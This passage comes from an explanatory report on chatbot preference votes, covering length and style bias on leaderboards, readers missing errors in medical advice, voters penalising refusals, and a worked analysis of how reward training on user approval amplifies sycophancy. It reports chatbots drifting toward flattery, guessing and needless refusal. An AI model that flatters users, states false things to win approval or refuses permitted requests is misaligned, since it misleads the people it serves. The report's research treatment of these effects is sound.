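| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Warmer responses tended to get more votes, but emoji on their own made almost no difference. The coefficient for length was more than five times as large as any for tone. After the researchers controlled for all these features, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

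Direct comparisons between tones show larger gaps. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to people who ask a chatbot to "roast" them and enjoy the result. These win rates do not account for which model wrote the answer, so they would overstate the effect of a positive tone if the strongest models of early 2025 were also the most cheerful.

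A negative tone can also coincide with mistakes. LMArena's example of a negative answer responds to a riddle about Sally, whose three brothers each have two sisters. The chatbot scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl and says she has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter could reject that answer for being rude or for being wrong, and the regression would count either vote against negative tone.

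### What Arena's ranking corrects for now

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which applied the same method to votes from a separate project. It adjusts for length, headings, lists and bold text. LMArena wrote in April 2025 that sentiment control would soon reach every category, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) has no entry adding tone or emoji from its start in July 2025 through October 2026. So the default ranking reduces the credit a model gets for the headings and extra paragraphs in the long ibuprofen answer, but not for any votes its sympathy won.

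The correction does not suit every kind of answer. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently for web-search answers than for ordinary chat, and made the uncorrected ranking the default for search while it studied the difference. For text, images, search and documents, Arena publishes rankings both with and without style control, so readers can see how much it changes the results.

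Arena has also corrected for influences unrelated to style. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. Such corrections depend on someone noticing a bias and finding a way to measure it.

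### Voters' taste for length has been steady

In 2025, LMArena released 140,000 conversations with their votes, collected between April 17 and July 25. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time. This fits the published coefficients for length, which were 0.249 in August 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025, even though the later regression also included tone. The release includes token and formatting counts for each conversation, so outside researchers can fit the regression themselves.

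The mix of prompts changed more than the preference for longer responses did. LMArena reported substantial increases in coding and hard prompts, and declines in mathematics and creative writing. Part of this may reflect a change in measurement, because LMArena had replaced the language model that sorts prompts into categories. It attributes most of an apparent fall in instruction-following prompts to the replacement. The new model also detects more of the hard prompts. Its error rates in LMArena's test imply that it would label about 20% more prompts as hard than the old model did, even if users had asked the same questions.

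A new interface also changed the models' scores. It let users continue a conversation after voting, with the winning answer passed to a new pair of models as context. About 70% of votes came from the first round of a conversation. Counting later rounds lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini models did better in later rounds if another Gemini model had written the previous answer. A rating can therefore change with the site's design even when voters' preference for length does not.

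### Other platforms find the same preference

Longer answers also tend to win on Scale's Showdown leaderboard. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 English words) longer than the competing answer won 67% of comparisons, while answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Assuming the side an answer appeared on had no effect, the other 13% were ties, and the longer answer won about 77% of the votes that picked a winner. These raw figures also include any advantage from strong models that happen to write longer answers.

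Showdown's regression uses the plain difference in tokens instead of a proportion. It also includes the number of formatting elements, each answer's load time, and whether the user had already been talking to that model. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most when the regression controlled for length. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. With all style controls in place, GPT-5 Chat moved from second to first.

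Formatting affected votes partly because two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned text without the markup that a chat application turns into headings and lists, and Scale displayed their output unchanged. Controlling only for formatting lifted o3 from ninth place to fifth. A developer could probably have regained some of the lost votes just by instructing the model to format its answers.

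Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggested that people may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledged that something it had not measured could explain the pattern. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) found that Arena voters liked reasoning models less than other models with similar benchmark scores, and attributed this to the reasoning models' slowness. Caoui compared different models, whereas Scale's regression accounts for each model's overall strength, so its estimate depends on battles in which a model took longer than usual, perhaps because it reasoned more. A company could find out whether the wait itself changes votes by delaying finished answers by a few seconds for randomly chosen users.

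*RSI Arena* gives two more estimates for length, both from far fewer votes. The project's first stage produced a coefficient of 0.169 from 795 votes, with a margin of error that included zero. The second produced 0.394 from 1,096 votes, so Arena's 0.249 lies between the two. The preference for length recurs across these platforms, but its size is uncertain with only hundreds of votes.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

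If a company trains a reward model on such votes, its chatbot can end up favoring length far more strongly than the voters did. When people choose the long answer 62% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.5 higher than the short one. Training then pushes the chatbot toward the higher-scoring long answer on every prompt, even though voters preferred the short answer 38% of the time.

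Under the RLHF formula given earlier, where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best-scoring chatbot has these odds of writing the long answer instead of the short one:

new odds = starting odds × e^((r_long − r_short)/β)

If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, a reward difference of 0.5 gives odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1. The voters' odds were only about 1.6 to 1. Optimizing for this reward therefore amplifies the voters' preference, though training may stop well before this limit, and a second reward for accuracy or brevity could offset the first.

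An early study, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023), found that longer answers accounted for much of the increase in reward during RLHF, and that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement. The study measured improvement by preference, so the result also cast doubt on that measure.

Automatic tests had the same weakness. In AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark at the time, an LLM judge compared a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues used a regression to predict how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. The regression's length term divides the gap in length by its standard deviation and then levels off, so an enormous gap counts for little more than a large one. The correction raised the benchmark's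 correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

An LLM judge's agreement with Arena's voters is limited evidence of its quality if the voters also favor long answers, because both may be swayed by presentation. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared LLM judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation.

More data may reduce the problem in some areas. *WorldPM* (2025) examined preference models, which predict people's choices as reward models do, trained on increasing amounts of data. Length influenced their judgments more than formatting did. On some tests, the effect of correcting for style shrank or stayed the same as training increased, which the researchers took as a sign that more training gradually overcomes the bias toward length. On subjective tests, however, the effect grew. Those tests resemble everyday chat, where voters have no answer key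 and a preference for length is hardest to distinguish from a preference for quality.

### Does length itself win the votes?

LMSYS warned in 2024 that its analysis was observational. It had not varied answer length experimentally, so whatever made an answer longer could also have made it better. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning problem, where writing out the steps lengthens the answer and can make it more accurate. Style control would then attribute votes to length that were actually due to the reasoning, and it would lower the scores of models that explain their work.

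Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether controlling for formatting would bring Compar:IA's ranking closer to tests of ability, as it should if formatting only distracts voters. With that control, the ranking matched every capability benchmark they could use slightly less well and four versions of LMArena's ranking slightly better. The differences were too small to settle the question, and Zilinskas and colleagues don't claim otherwise. But the result doesn't support the idea that good layout merely hides a model's weaknesses.

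People with expertise can also prefer longer answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, the winning answers were systematically longer.

A randomized experiment could separate style from content. Researchers would take one answer, write a second version with the same facts and advice in a different style, and randomly choose which version each voter sees against the same rival. With enough voters, any difference in win rates would come from the change in style. Formatting is easy to test this way because software can remove heading and bold formatting without changing any words. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of both length and formatting.

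Length is much harder to vary alone. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) compared training on short, rewritten answers, typically 143 characters long, with training on the originals, typically 1,076. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers also cut the original answers to the shorter length. This kept the opening, which usually commits to an answer, and removed the later clarifying questions and caveats. The cut answers were therefore more assertive as well as shorter, so the researchers could not attribute the results to length alone.

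*JudgmentBench* (2026) came closer to a direct test of people's choices. It used answers deliberately generated to differ in quality, and always picking the longer answer would have identified the better one 99.3% of the time. The human judges picked the better answer only 66.9% of the time, so they were not choosing by length alone. In the pairs with the smallest gaps in length, they still picked it 64.0% of the time.

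The researchers then reversed the length difference by having the model write a new answer that was longer than the excellent one. They asked the original judges to compare the two in random order. To interpret the change in votes, they considered a simple case in which the reversal flips the contribution of length and changes nothing else. Suppose the excellent answer's share of the votes fell from 67% to 55%, or from 17 points above an even split to 5. Half the sum of those margins, 11 points, would be unrelated to length, and half the difference, 6 points, would be associated with it.

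The researchers caution that this method does not separate a bias toward length from a preference for substance. The new answer contains added material, which judges may like for good reason. A better experiment would add words that carry no information, such as repetition, and have independent readers confirm that the two versions make the same claims. This would show how much voters reward padding, though not how they respond to useful detail.

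### When style is part of a good answer

Some of what style control removes is useful to readers. A person comparing five phone plans can find the price faster in a table than in a paragraph, and a worried patient may take in advice better if it starts with a kind sentence. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers optimize models for the preferences of millions of people.

Caoui's analysis supports part of that argument, because voters' taste in style depended on what they had asked. Bold text, tables and lists went with the largest gains in votes when people asked for information or practical guidance. Complex language went with more votes in mathematics and coding, but fewer on most requests for practical guidance. Preferences that fit the task this well probably reflect more than a liking for decoration.

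Caoui also estimated how much better off users became as chatbots improved between July 2024 and July 2025. For the average user, 61% of the gain came from more capable models and the rest from style that suited people better. In coding, capability accounted for 71%. Tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44% to 47% of the gain in practical guidance, depending on whether people used several companies' models or only one.

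Those estimates assume that people benefit from whatever they choose. That assumption is reasonable for the table of phone plans, since the reader can see whether the table helps. It fails for the ibuprofen question, where someone who picks the kinder answer gets false reassurance, but the calculation still counts the choice as a benefit.

At least some of people's preference for longer answers is deliberate, and it varies from person to person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what participants said they valued in AI answers with how they rated actual ones. Length carried the most weight in the ratings, although the survey had not mentioned it. In their own words, 32% of participants praised detail and 12% praised brevity. Participants who had more often asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. A single correction for length therefore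 cannot suit both the people who want detail and the people who want brevity.

One way to distinguish a benefit from a bias is to ask whether voters would make the same choice if they knew how good the content was. Someone who learns that both phone-plan answers are correct may still want the table, in which case the table is a benefit. Someone who learns that the long ibuprofen answer is wrong would presumably switch to the short one, which would mean the long answer's headings and sympathy had misled them. Researchers could test this by having people vote, showing them an expert's corrections, and letting them vote again.

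The right ranking also depends on the decision. A developer choosing a model to build on should look at scores with style held fixed, because written instructions can often change a model's layout or length but, as Caoui notes, have less effect on its deeper attributes. A company choosing between two finished chatbots will ship the style along with the content, so it also needs the votes uncorrected for style and a separate check of the facts.

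Style and content are hardest to separate when an answer expresses doubt. Caoui found that Arena's voters strongly disliked tentative answers. Voters are right to penalize hedging when the facts are settled, because it wastes the reader's time. But when a chatbot says that a drug "may" be unsafe because the evidence is mixed, a developer who removes "may" to win votes makes the answer less accurate.

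## Do people prefer the answers that are correct and safe?

People usually prefer correct and safe answers when they can tell which they are. Ordinary readers often can't, and paid annotators don't always check. Clinicians notice more, and in a study of over 5,000 comparisons they rarely chose an answer they had scored as less safe. But when two answers are equally safe, other qualities decide the vote, and an answer can win even when both are dangerous. Refusals are a separate problem because voters find nothing to like in them, even when the request is harmful.

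### Answers with deliberate mistakes

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how much factual errors count against an answer. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 questions that need no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress. Six kinds were about 100 words long: one correct, one with a single minor factual error, one with about three minor errors, one with about three major errors, and two that were factually correct but had spelling or grammatical mistakes. The other six kinds matched these but were about 50 words long. Wu and Aji added the intended mistakes to any answer that lacked them.

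Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major errors included bad advice, such as an answer about stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji recruited 377 American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers compared every kind of answer with every other, in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons in total, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Wu and Aji also recruited 20 "experts" to judge a sample of 200 comparisons. They held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but not necessarily in the subject of the question, so "educated readers" describes them better. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1 served as LLM judges. The table gives ratings on the same scale as Arena's.

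| Kind of answer | Crowd | Educated readers | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 | 1,482 | 1,320 |
| One minor error | 1,074 | 1,137 | 1,415 | 1,265 |
| Several minor errors | 1,032 | 1,024 | 1,206 | 1,182 |
| Several major errors | 1,025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1,015 | 1,108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1,029 | 1,096 | 1,052 |

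Several major errors lowered an answer's rating among crowd workers by 66 points, grammatical mistakes by 76, and halving its length by 121. These ratings imply that a crowd worker would choose the long answer with major errors over the short correct one about 58% of the time, ties aside. An educated reader would do so about 31% of the time.

The educated readers' ratings are less certain because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. All ratings also start at 1,000 and move a little with each comparison, so after so few, the true gap between correct and false answers may be wider than the table shows.

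Many of the crowd workers probably skimmed the answers. Anyone who reads the advice about coffee carefully can see that it is bad, so ignorance can't explain much of the crowd's result. Wu and Aji then asked separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, the crowd still rated short answers with major errors (955) almost as highly as short correct ones (963).

The separate questions did help GPT-4. When it judged answers as a whole, it rated the long answer with several minor errors above the short correct one, 1,206 to 1,096. On accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answer higher, 1,158 to 993. GPT-4 could often detect the errors, but gave more weight to length and detail in its overall judgments. Splitting up the question helps this kind of judge, but not someone who never noticed the error.

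### Confident wording and missed errors

People are more likely to miss a false statement when it is worded confidently. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed several language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers from Prolific marked the errors they saw, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The workers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones.

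The workers wrongly thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers generated without instructions about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false. The researchers knew what they were testing for and acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased.

In another experiment, one group of workers marked ten types of error in 900 texts, and a different group rated their overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score the most. Factual errors and misstatements of information supplied in the prompt lowered it much less. Workers also agreed with each other far more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64), which are harder to spot.

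Hosking and colleagues found another problem that affects rubrics as well as votes. As an attention check, they sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have lowered their ratings of the answer's other qualities.

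Both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. Current models make fewer mistakes of the kind Wu and Aji planted, and the mistakes that remain are probably harder to notice. That would make a careless reader's vote an even weaker check on factual accuracy.

### Lay readers of medical advice

Even a careful reader may be unable to find an error in medical advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and collected 30 of the doctors' replies and 60 answers from GPT-3. A panel of four physicians had judged half of the GPT-3 answers highly accurate and the other half not. In the main comparison, 96 lay participants each rated ten answers without knowing their source.

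| Lay participants' ratings | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' replies, with no statistically significant differences. Length can't explain this, because all three groups of answers averaged between 40 and 47 words.

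The result is weaker than the study's title suggests. Each physician on the panel answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether an answer was accurate, and one "yes" with three "maybes" was enough to put it in the low-accuracy group, so some answers in that group were doubtful rather than false. The doctors' replies were short forum posts, some hurried and full of typos, so they set a low standard for readability. On average, participants did rate the accurate AI answers above the less accurate ones on every measure in the table. They were also imagining themselves as the patient, not asking about an illness of their own.

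*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compares newer chatbots in the same way, though with only ten lay people and five physicians. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, and gave ChatGPT the best scores. The lay participants rated all the models favorably and hardly distinguished between them. They also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers as more accurate and complete.

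Other evidence is more encouraging. In *But it sounded confident*, participants read chatbot advice about symptoms and often recognized when it was inaccurate. Accuracy affected their trust more than anything else the study varied, and it made little difference whether the chatbot's tone was confident or tentative. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hosking and colleagues, because participants tended to perceive the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative. The change in tone may have been too slight to notice.

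People probably recognize bad advice about familiar symptoms more easily than a false claim about a drug interaction. None of these studies sorted errors by how much knowledge a reader needs to catch them. That breakdown would be the most useful thing for a company to know, because lay users' votes will discourage the kinds of errors they can spot but may reward the kinds they can't.

Patients' preference for detailed AI answers is often harmless. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that people in many studies judged AI answers more complete or helpful than physicians' answers. Clinicians who checked the AI answers found occasional inaccuracies but generally no major harmful errors. A patient who always picks the more detailed answer will have no warning on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

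### Clinicians' votes and their own safety scores

An obvious remedy is to let clinicians vote instead. *Preferred, Not Safer* examines whether that works, using data from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform where clinicians assess language models' medical answers. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 choices between two answers without knowing which models had written them. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or −2 counts as a failure, meaning the answer could mislead or harm a patient.

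This design is unusually informative because the same clinician votes on a pair and scores both answers. To check whether votes and scores agreed, the researchers report how often the chosen answer scored worse than the rejected one, and how often it scored no better, across 5,168 comparisons with complete data. The difference between the two figures is how often the answers tied.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Scores equal | Chosen answer scored lower |
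|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

Clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time when harmlessness scores differed (54.0% of all votes, out of 58.0%), and the more accurate answer 97% of the time when accuracy scores differed. The paper nonetheless concludes that clinicians' preference is a poor proxy for safety. It emphasizes that in 46.0% of votes the chosen answer was no safer than the other, and says those votes carry no positive safety signal. But most of them were ties in harmlessness. If both answers are safe, a clinician has to choose on some other ground, and choosing the clearer one is sensible.

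Those percentages may overstate how closely the votes match correctness and safety. In Hosking and colleagues' study, workers' overall impression of a text affected their judgment of its facts, and a clinician who already prefers one answer might also score it as safer. Having one group of clinicians vote and another score the same answers would remove that influence.

The paper's other main argument compares what best predicts a vote. The researchers fitted one regression with the two answers' differences in accuracy and harmlessness, and another with their differences in length, clarity and completeness, which the paper calls surface features. They measured each regression's success by McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features predict no better than a coin toss and 1 if they predict every vote with certainty. In a comparison with two equally likely outcomes, the measure has a simple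 translation:

typical probability given to the actual choice = 0.5^(1 − R²)

The safety features had a pseudo-R² of 0.551, which corresponds to a probability of about 73%. The surface features had 0.588, or about 75%. All the features together reached 0.731, or about 83%.

A gap of two percentage points is weak evidence that presentation matters more than safety. The two sets of features also overlap heavily, and each can predict most of what the other can. Adding the surface features to the safety features raises the pseudo-R² by 0.18, and adding the safety features to the surface features raises it by 0.14. An answer with good reasoning is often also accurate, clear and complete.

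The labels are also debatable, because completeness, which clinicians scored themselves, is hardly a surface feature in medicine. Failing to mention that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril, for example, makes an answer both incomplete and unsafe. Length alone would be a better measure of presentation. The other features do improve the regression's predictions, which shows that clinicians' votes reflect more than their scores for accuracy and harmlessness, but some of that improvement probably comes from medically relevant content.

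The paper also argues that knowledge of the field does not weaken this attraction to well-presented answers. The study can't support that claim because only clinicians voted. Testing it would require lay people to vote on the same answers, as ordinary annotators did in the MultiPref data.

### Do the most popular medical models fail more often?

Votes can agree with safety scores on individual comparisons and still produce a ranking that doesn't reflect safety. The paper's main example is OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B, which came first in clinicians' preference but was one of the riskiest models, with 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings being failures. The next two models were among the safest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the paper contrasts with GPT-OSS 120B, came second and failed 7.2% of the time, and DeepSeek-Chat came third with the lowest failure rate, 5.0%.

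A chart in the paper shows a rank correlation of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures, which would be a fairly strong relationship. But the 12 models in the paper's results table give a rank correlation of about −0.06, or practically none. The ordinary correlation calculated from the table is also −0.06, while the chart shows −0.61. (The sign depends on whether a high number means a popular or an unpopular model, but the size doesn't.) The text mentions 13 models, so one is missing from the table, but even the most extreme results for it could move the rank correlation only to about −0.26.

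Some of the paper's other statements don't match the table either. The paper says that some of the most preferred models had negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy, but in the table no model has a negative average for harmlessness, and only Qwen-VL Max, ninth in preference, has one for accuracy. The paper also reports that half of all long answers failed on harmlessness, compared with 23% of short ones. No model in the table failed more than 18.0% of the time, so the figures apparently come from different data or definitions.

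A correlation near zero still means that the preference ranking is a poor guide to failure rates in this dataset, but it does not mean that popular models are more dangerous. The researchers also acknowledge that the models faced different cases. Some were given electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are traces of the heart's electrical activity, and 89.9% of the answers about ECGs were inaccurate or harmful. The five models that were given ECGs failed on accuracy between 26% and 42% of the time, while the other seven failed between 0% and 18% of the time. A model could win most of its ECG comparisons because its rivals did worse, and still have a high failure rate. Differences in difficulty could therefore hide a real link between preference and safety.

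### Letting safety scores overrule votes

The researchers propose a ranking that corrects clinicians' votes using their own scores. If a clinician chose one answer but gave the other a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy, the method reverses the vote. For example, if a pharmacist chooses the long ibuprofen answer for its kindness but scores the short one as more accurate, the method counts a win for the short answer. It then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the corrected votes.

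In the 5,168 comparisons with full data, the method can reverse at most 6.1% of votes, which is the sum of the two contradiction rates. That is enough to reorder closely matched models. For example, if model A beats model B in 520 of 1,000 votes and the method reverses 40 of A's wins, B leads 520 to 480. The paper reports that several more cautious models rose after the adjustment.

The rule reverses the vote whether a clinician scores the chosen answer one point lower for harmlessness or four points lower. It does so even if the chosen answer is much more accurate and only slightly less harmless. The clinicians also agreed with each other less about accuracy than about harmlessness, so a different clinician might have triggered different reversals.

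A more basic weakness is that the method only compares the two answers the clinician sees. If both score −2 for harmlessness, the vote still counts and a dangerous answer wins. The researchers call the result context-dependent and don't present it as a definitive safety ranking. They also recommend publishing failure rates separately from preferences, which addresses this weakness by showing how often each model's answers are unsafe, regardless of which answers they were compared with.

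### Why expertise is not enough

Asking experts which answer is better overall invites them to consider presentation. A pharmacist who sees two correct answers about ibuprofen should choose the one that a patient will understand. But it is a mistake for a company to treat these votes as a safety check. To learn whether the answers are safe, the company has to ask people with the relevant knowledge specifically about safety.

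Asking experts separate questions doesn't stop presentation from influencing them, however. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 physicians who answered medical questions first alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the bad advice 92% of the time if it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. Citations also helped when the physician had been wrong and the model was right, raising the share who accepted the correction from 34% to 77%.

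A citation gives a reader a reason to believe a claim. The study also sorted the model's answers by whether their citations supported them, instead of adding citations at random, so the wrong answers with supporting citations may have come from harder questions. Still, many of these physicians abandoned a correct judgment even though they were trying to get the facts right, not choosing the answer they liked.

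Knowing where an answer came from can also sway physicians. In a small additional test by Shekar and colleagues, three physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower than the doctors' replies for accuracy and completeness. Among six other physicians who didn't know the source, the ratings did not differ significantly. Some of the contrast may reflect individual standards, since the two groups were different people, but the result supports hiding the source from experts as well as from the crowd.

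### How voters treat refusals

Declining to answer is sometimes the safest response, but Arena's voters rarely reward it, according to *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025). Pasch analyzed 49,938 votes on single-question conversations. He labeled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest with about 88% accuracy. The classifier separated ethical refusals, where the model cites harm, law or propriety, from technical ones, where the model lacks some ability or information, such as today's gold price.

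| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Technical refusals won 13% of the time against ordinary answers, and ethical refusals won 4%. Refusals are usually short, which also lowers their chance of winning. Pasch controlled for length, the models involved and how closely the response matched the prompt, and still found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

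Many voters had good reason to be annoyed by ethical refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects categories such as violence and illegal activity, flagged 30% of the prompts that drew one. Some of the rest were requests for lighthearted jokes or ways to cheat in video games. Voters were somewhat more forgiving when the tool had flagged the prompt, with ethical refusals winning 11% of those votes and 7% of the others. They won 15% when the prompt concerned illegal activity. The tool can miss harmful prompts, so some unflagged ones may have deserved a refusal.

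These votes can't show whether a refusal was right, because the voter is the person who made the request. A false answer about ibuprofen endangers the person who asked, but an answer that explains how to break into someone's email endangers the owner of the account, who has no vote. Adding more voters of the same kind wouldn't correct this. Using experts wouldn't correct it either, unless they were instructed to consider people outside the conversation.

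LLM judges are more lenient toward ethical refusals than voters are. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs of answers that voters had judged. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% among voters. The LLM judges declared fewer ties, which explains part of the gap. Leaving ties out, ethical refusals won 14% of voters' decisions, 38% of GPT-4o's and 32% of Llama's. The figures for technical refusals were much closer, at 26% for voters, 31% for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama. Pasch suggests that the judges' own safety training taught them to approve of ethical refusals, and takes no position on whether the judges or the voters are right. A company that replaces voters with an LLM judge would therefore get a chatbot that refuses more, even if nobody had decided that it should.

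Refusals also affect what people do next, though less consistently. Because chatbots write with some randomness, the same model may answer a risky prompt once and refuse a nearly identical one later. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared such cases in conversation logs to estimate how a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, a refusal reduced that chance by between 3 and 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

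Continued use is an ambiguous measure here, because people may leave satisfied after a full answer or stay to rephrase a request that was refused. One of the 13 estimates was positive, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and Kireyev attributes it to users who kept trying. A company that tracks only whether people keep chatting could mistake these users' frustration for interest.

Users' reactions to a refusal depend partly on how the chatbot declines. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals did better when they were longer or addressed the specific request. Answers that raised an ethical concern but still tried to help won 27% of their votes against ordinary answers, compared with 4% for outright refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial help the least negative. In that study, the chatbot's response strategy affected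 whether people considered its behavior ethical far more than the intent behind the request did.

People can prefer a made-up answer to no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (false information that a model presents as fact), and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Even with explanations, average satisfaction across all answers stayed slightly below that of participants whose chatbot never refused. A company that judged its chatbot by satisfaction alone would have a reason to let the model guess.

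## What does training on user approval do to a model?

Training a chatbot on user approval increases the approval it gets and changes its manner. When Meta trained its assistant partly on users' heart reactions, the rate of hearts rose by as much as 28%. The assistant also became more cheerful, said goodbye to people who weren't leaving, and scored lower on helpfulness. Evidence that such training teaches a chatbot to mislead people is weaker. The best-known experiment had serious bugs, and when other researchers corrected and repeated one part of it, the result for that part reversed.

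### How a small bias takes over

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. The chatbot's developer scores each possible answer using a main reward for accuracy and usefulness, plus a prediction of how users will rate it.

| Invented scores | Main reward | Predicted thumbs |
|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If thumbs have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

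candid answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer gets the higher total reward once w, the weight on thumbs ratings, exceeds 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. At that point the main reward still has more than twice the weight of the thumbs ratings, but the two answers differ by only 0.2 on the main reward and by 0.5 on thumbs ratings. A company that looks only at the weights would underestimate how much the thumbs ratings matter.

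How far behavior then moves depends on β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If that model is equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, raising w from 0.25 to 0.35 increases the share of flattering answers from 44% to 61%. If β is 0.01, the same increase in w raises the share from 8% to 99%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases agreement with a user's false claim. In the notation used here, their result is

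change in the share of agreeing answers = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of agreeing answers before training. The term m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement increases when m₁ is larger than m₀. Because the exponential magnifies the highest rewards, a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can be enough, even if corrections score better on average.

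Because of the factor p(1 − p), training does little to increase agreement with a false claim if the model almost never agreed with it before. With a reward advantage of 0.3 for agreement and a β of 0.1, a model that agreed 20% of the time would end up agreeing 83% of the time, while one that agreed once in 10,000 answers would reach only 0.2%. Training is therefore unlikely to make a chatbot agree with a user who names the wrong capital city if it firmly knows the right one, but it could make the chatbot much more agreeable about a business plan it is unsure how to judge.

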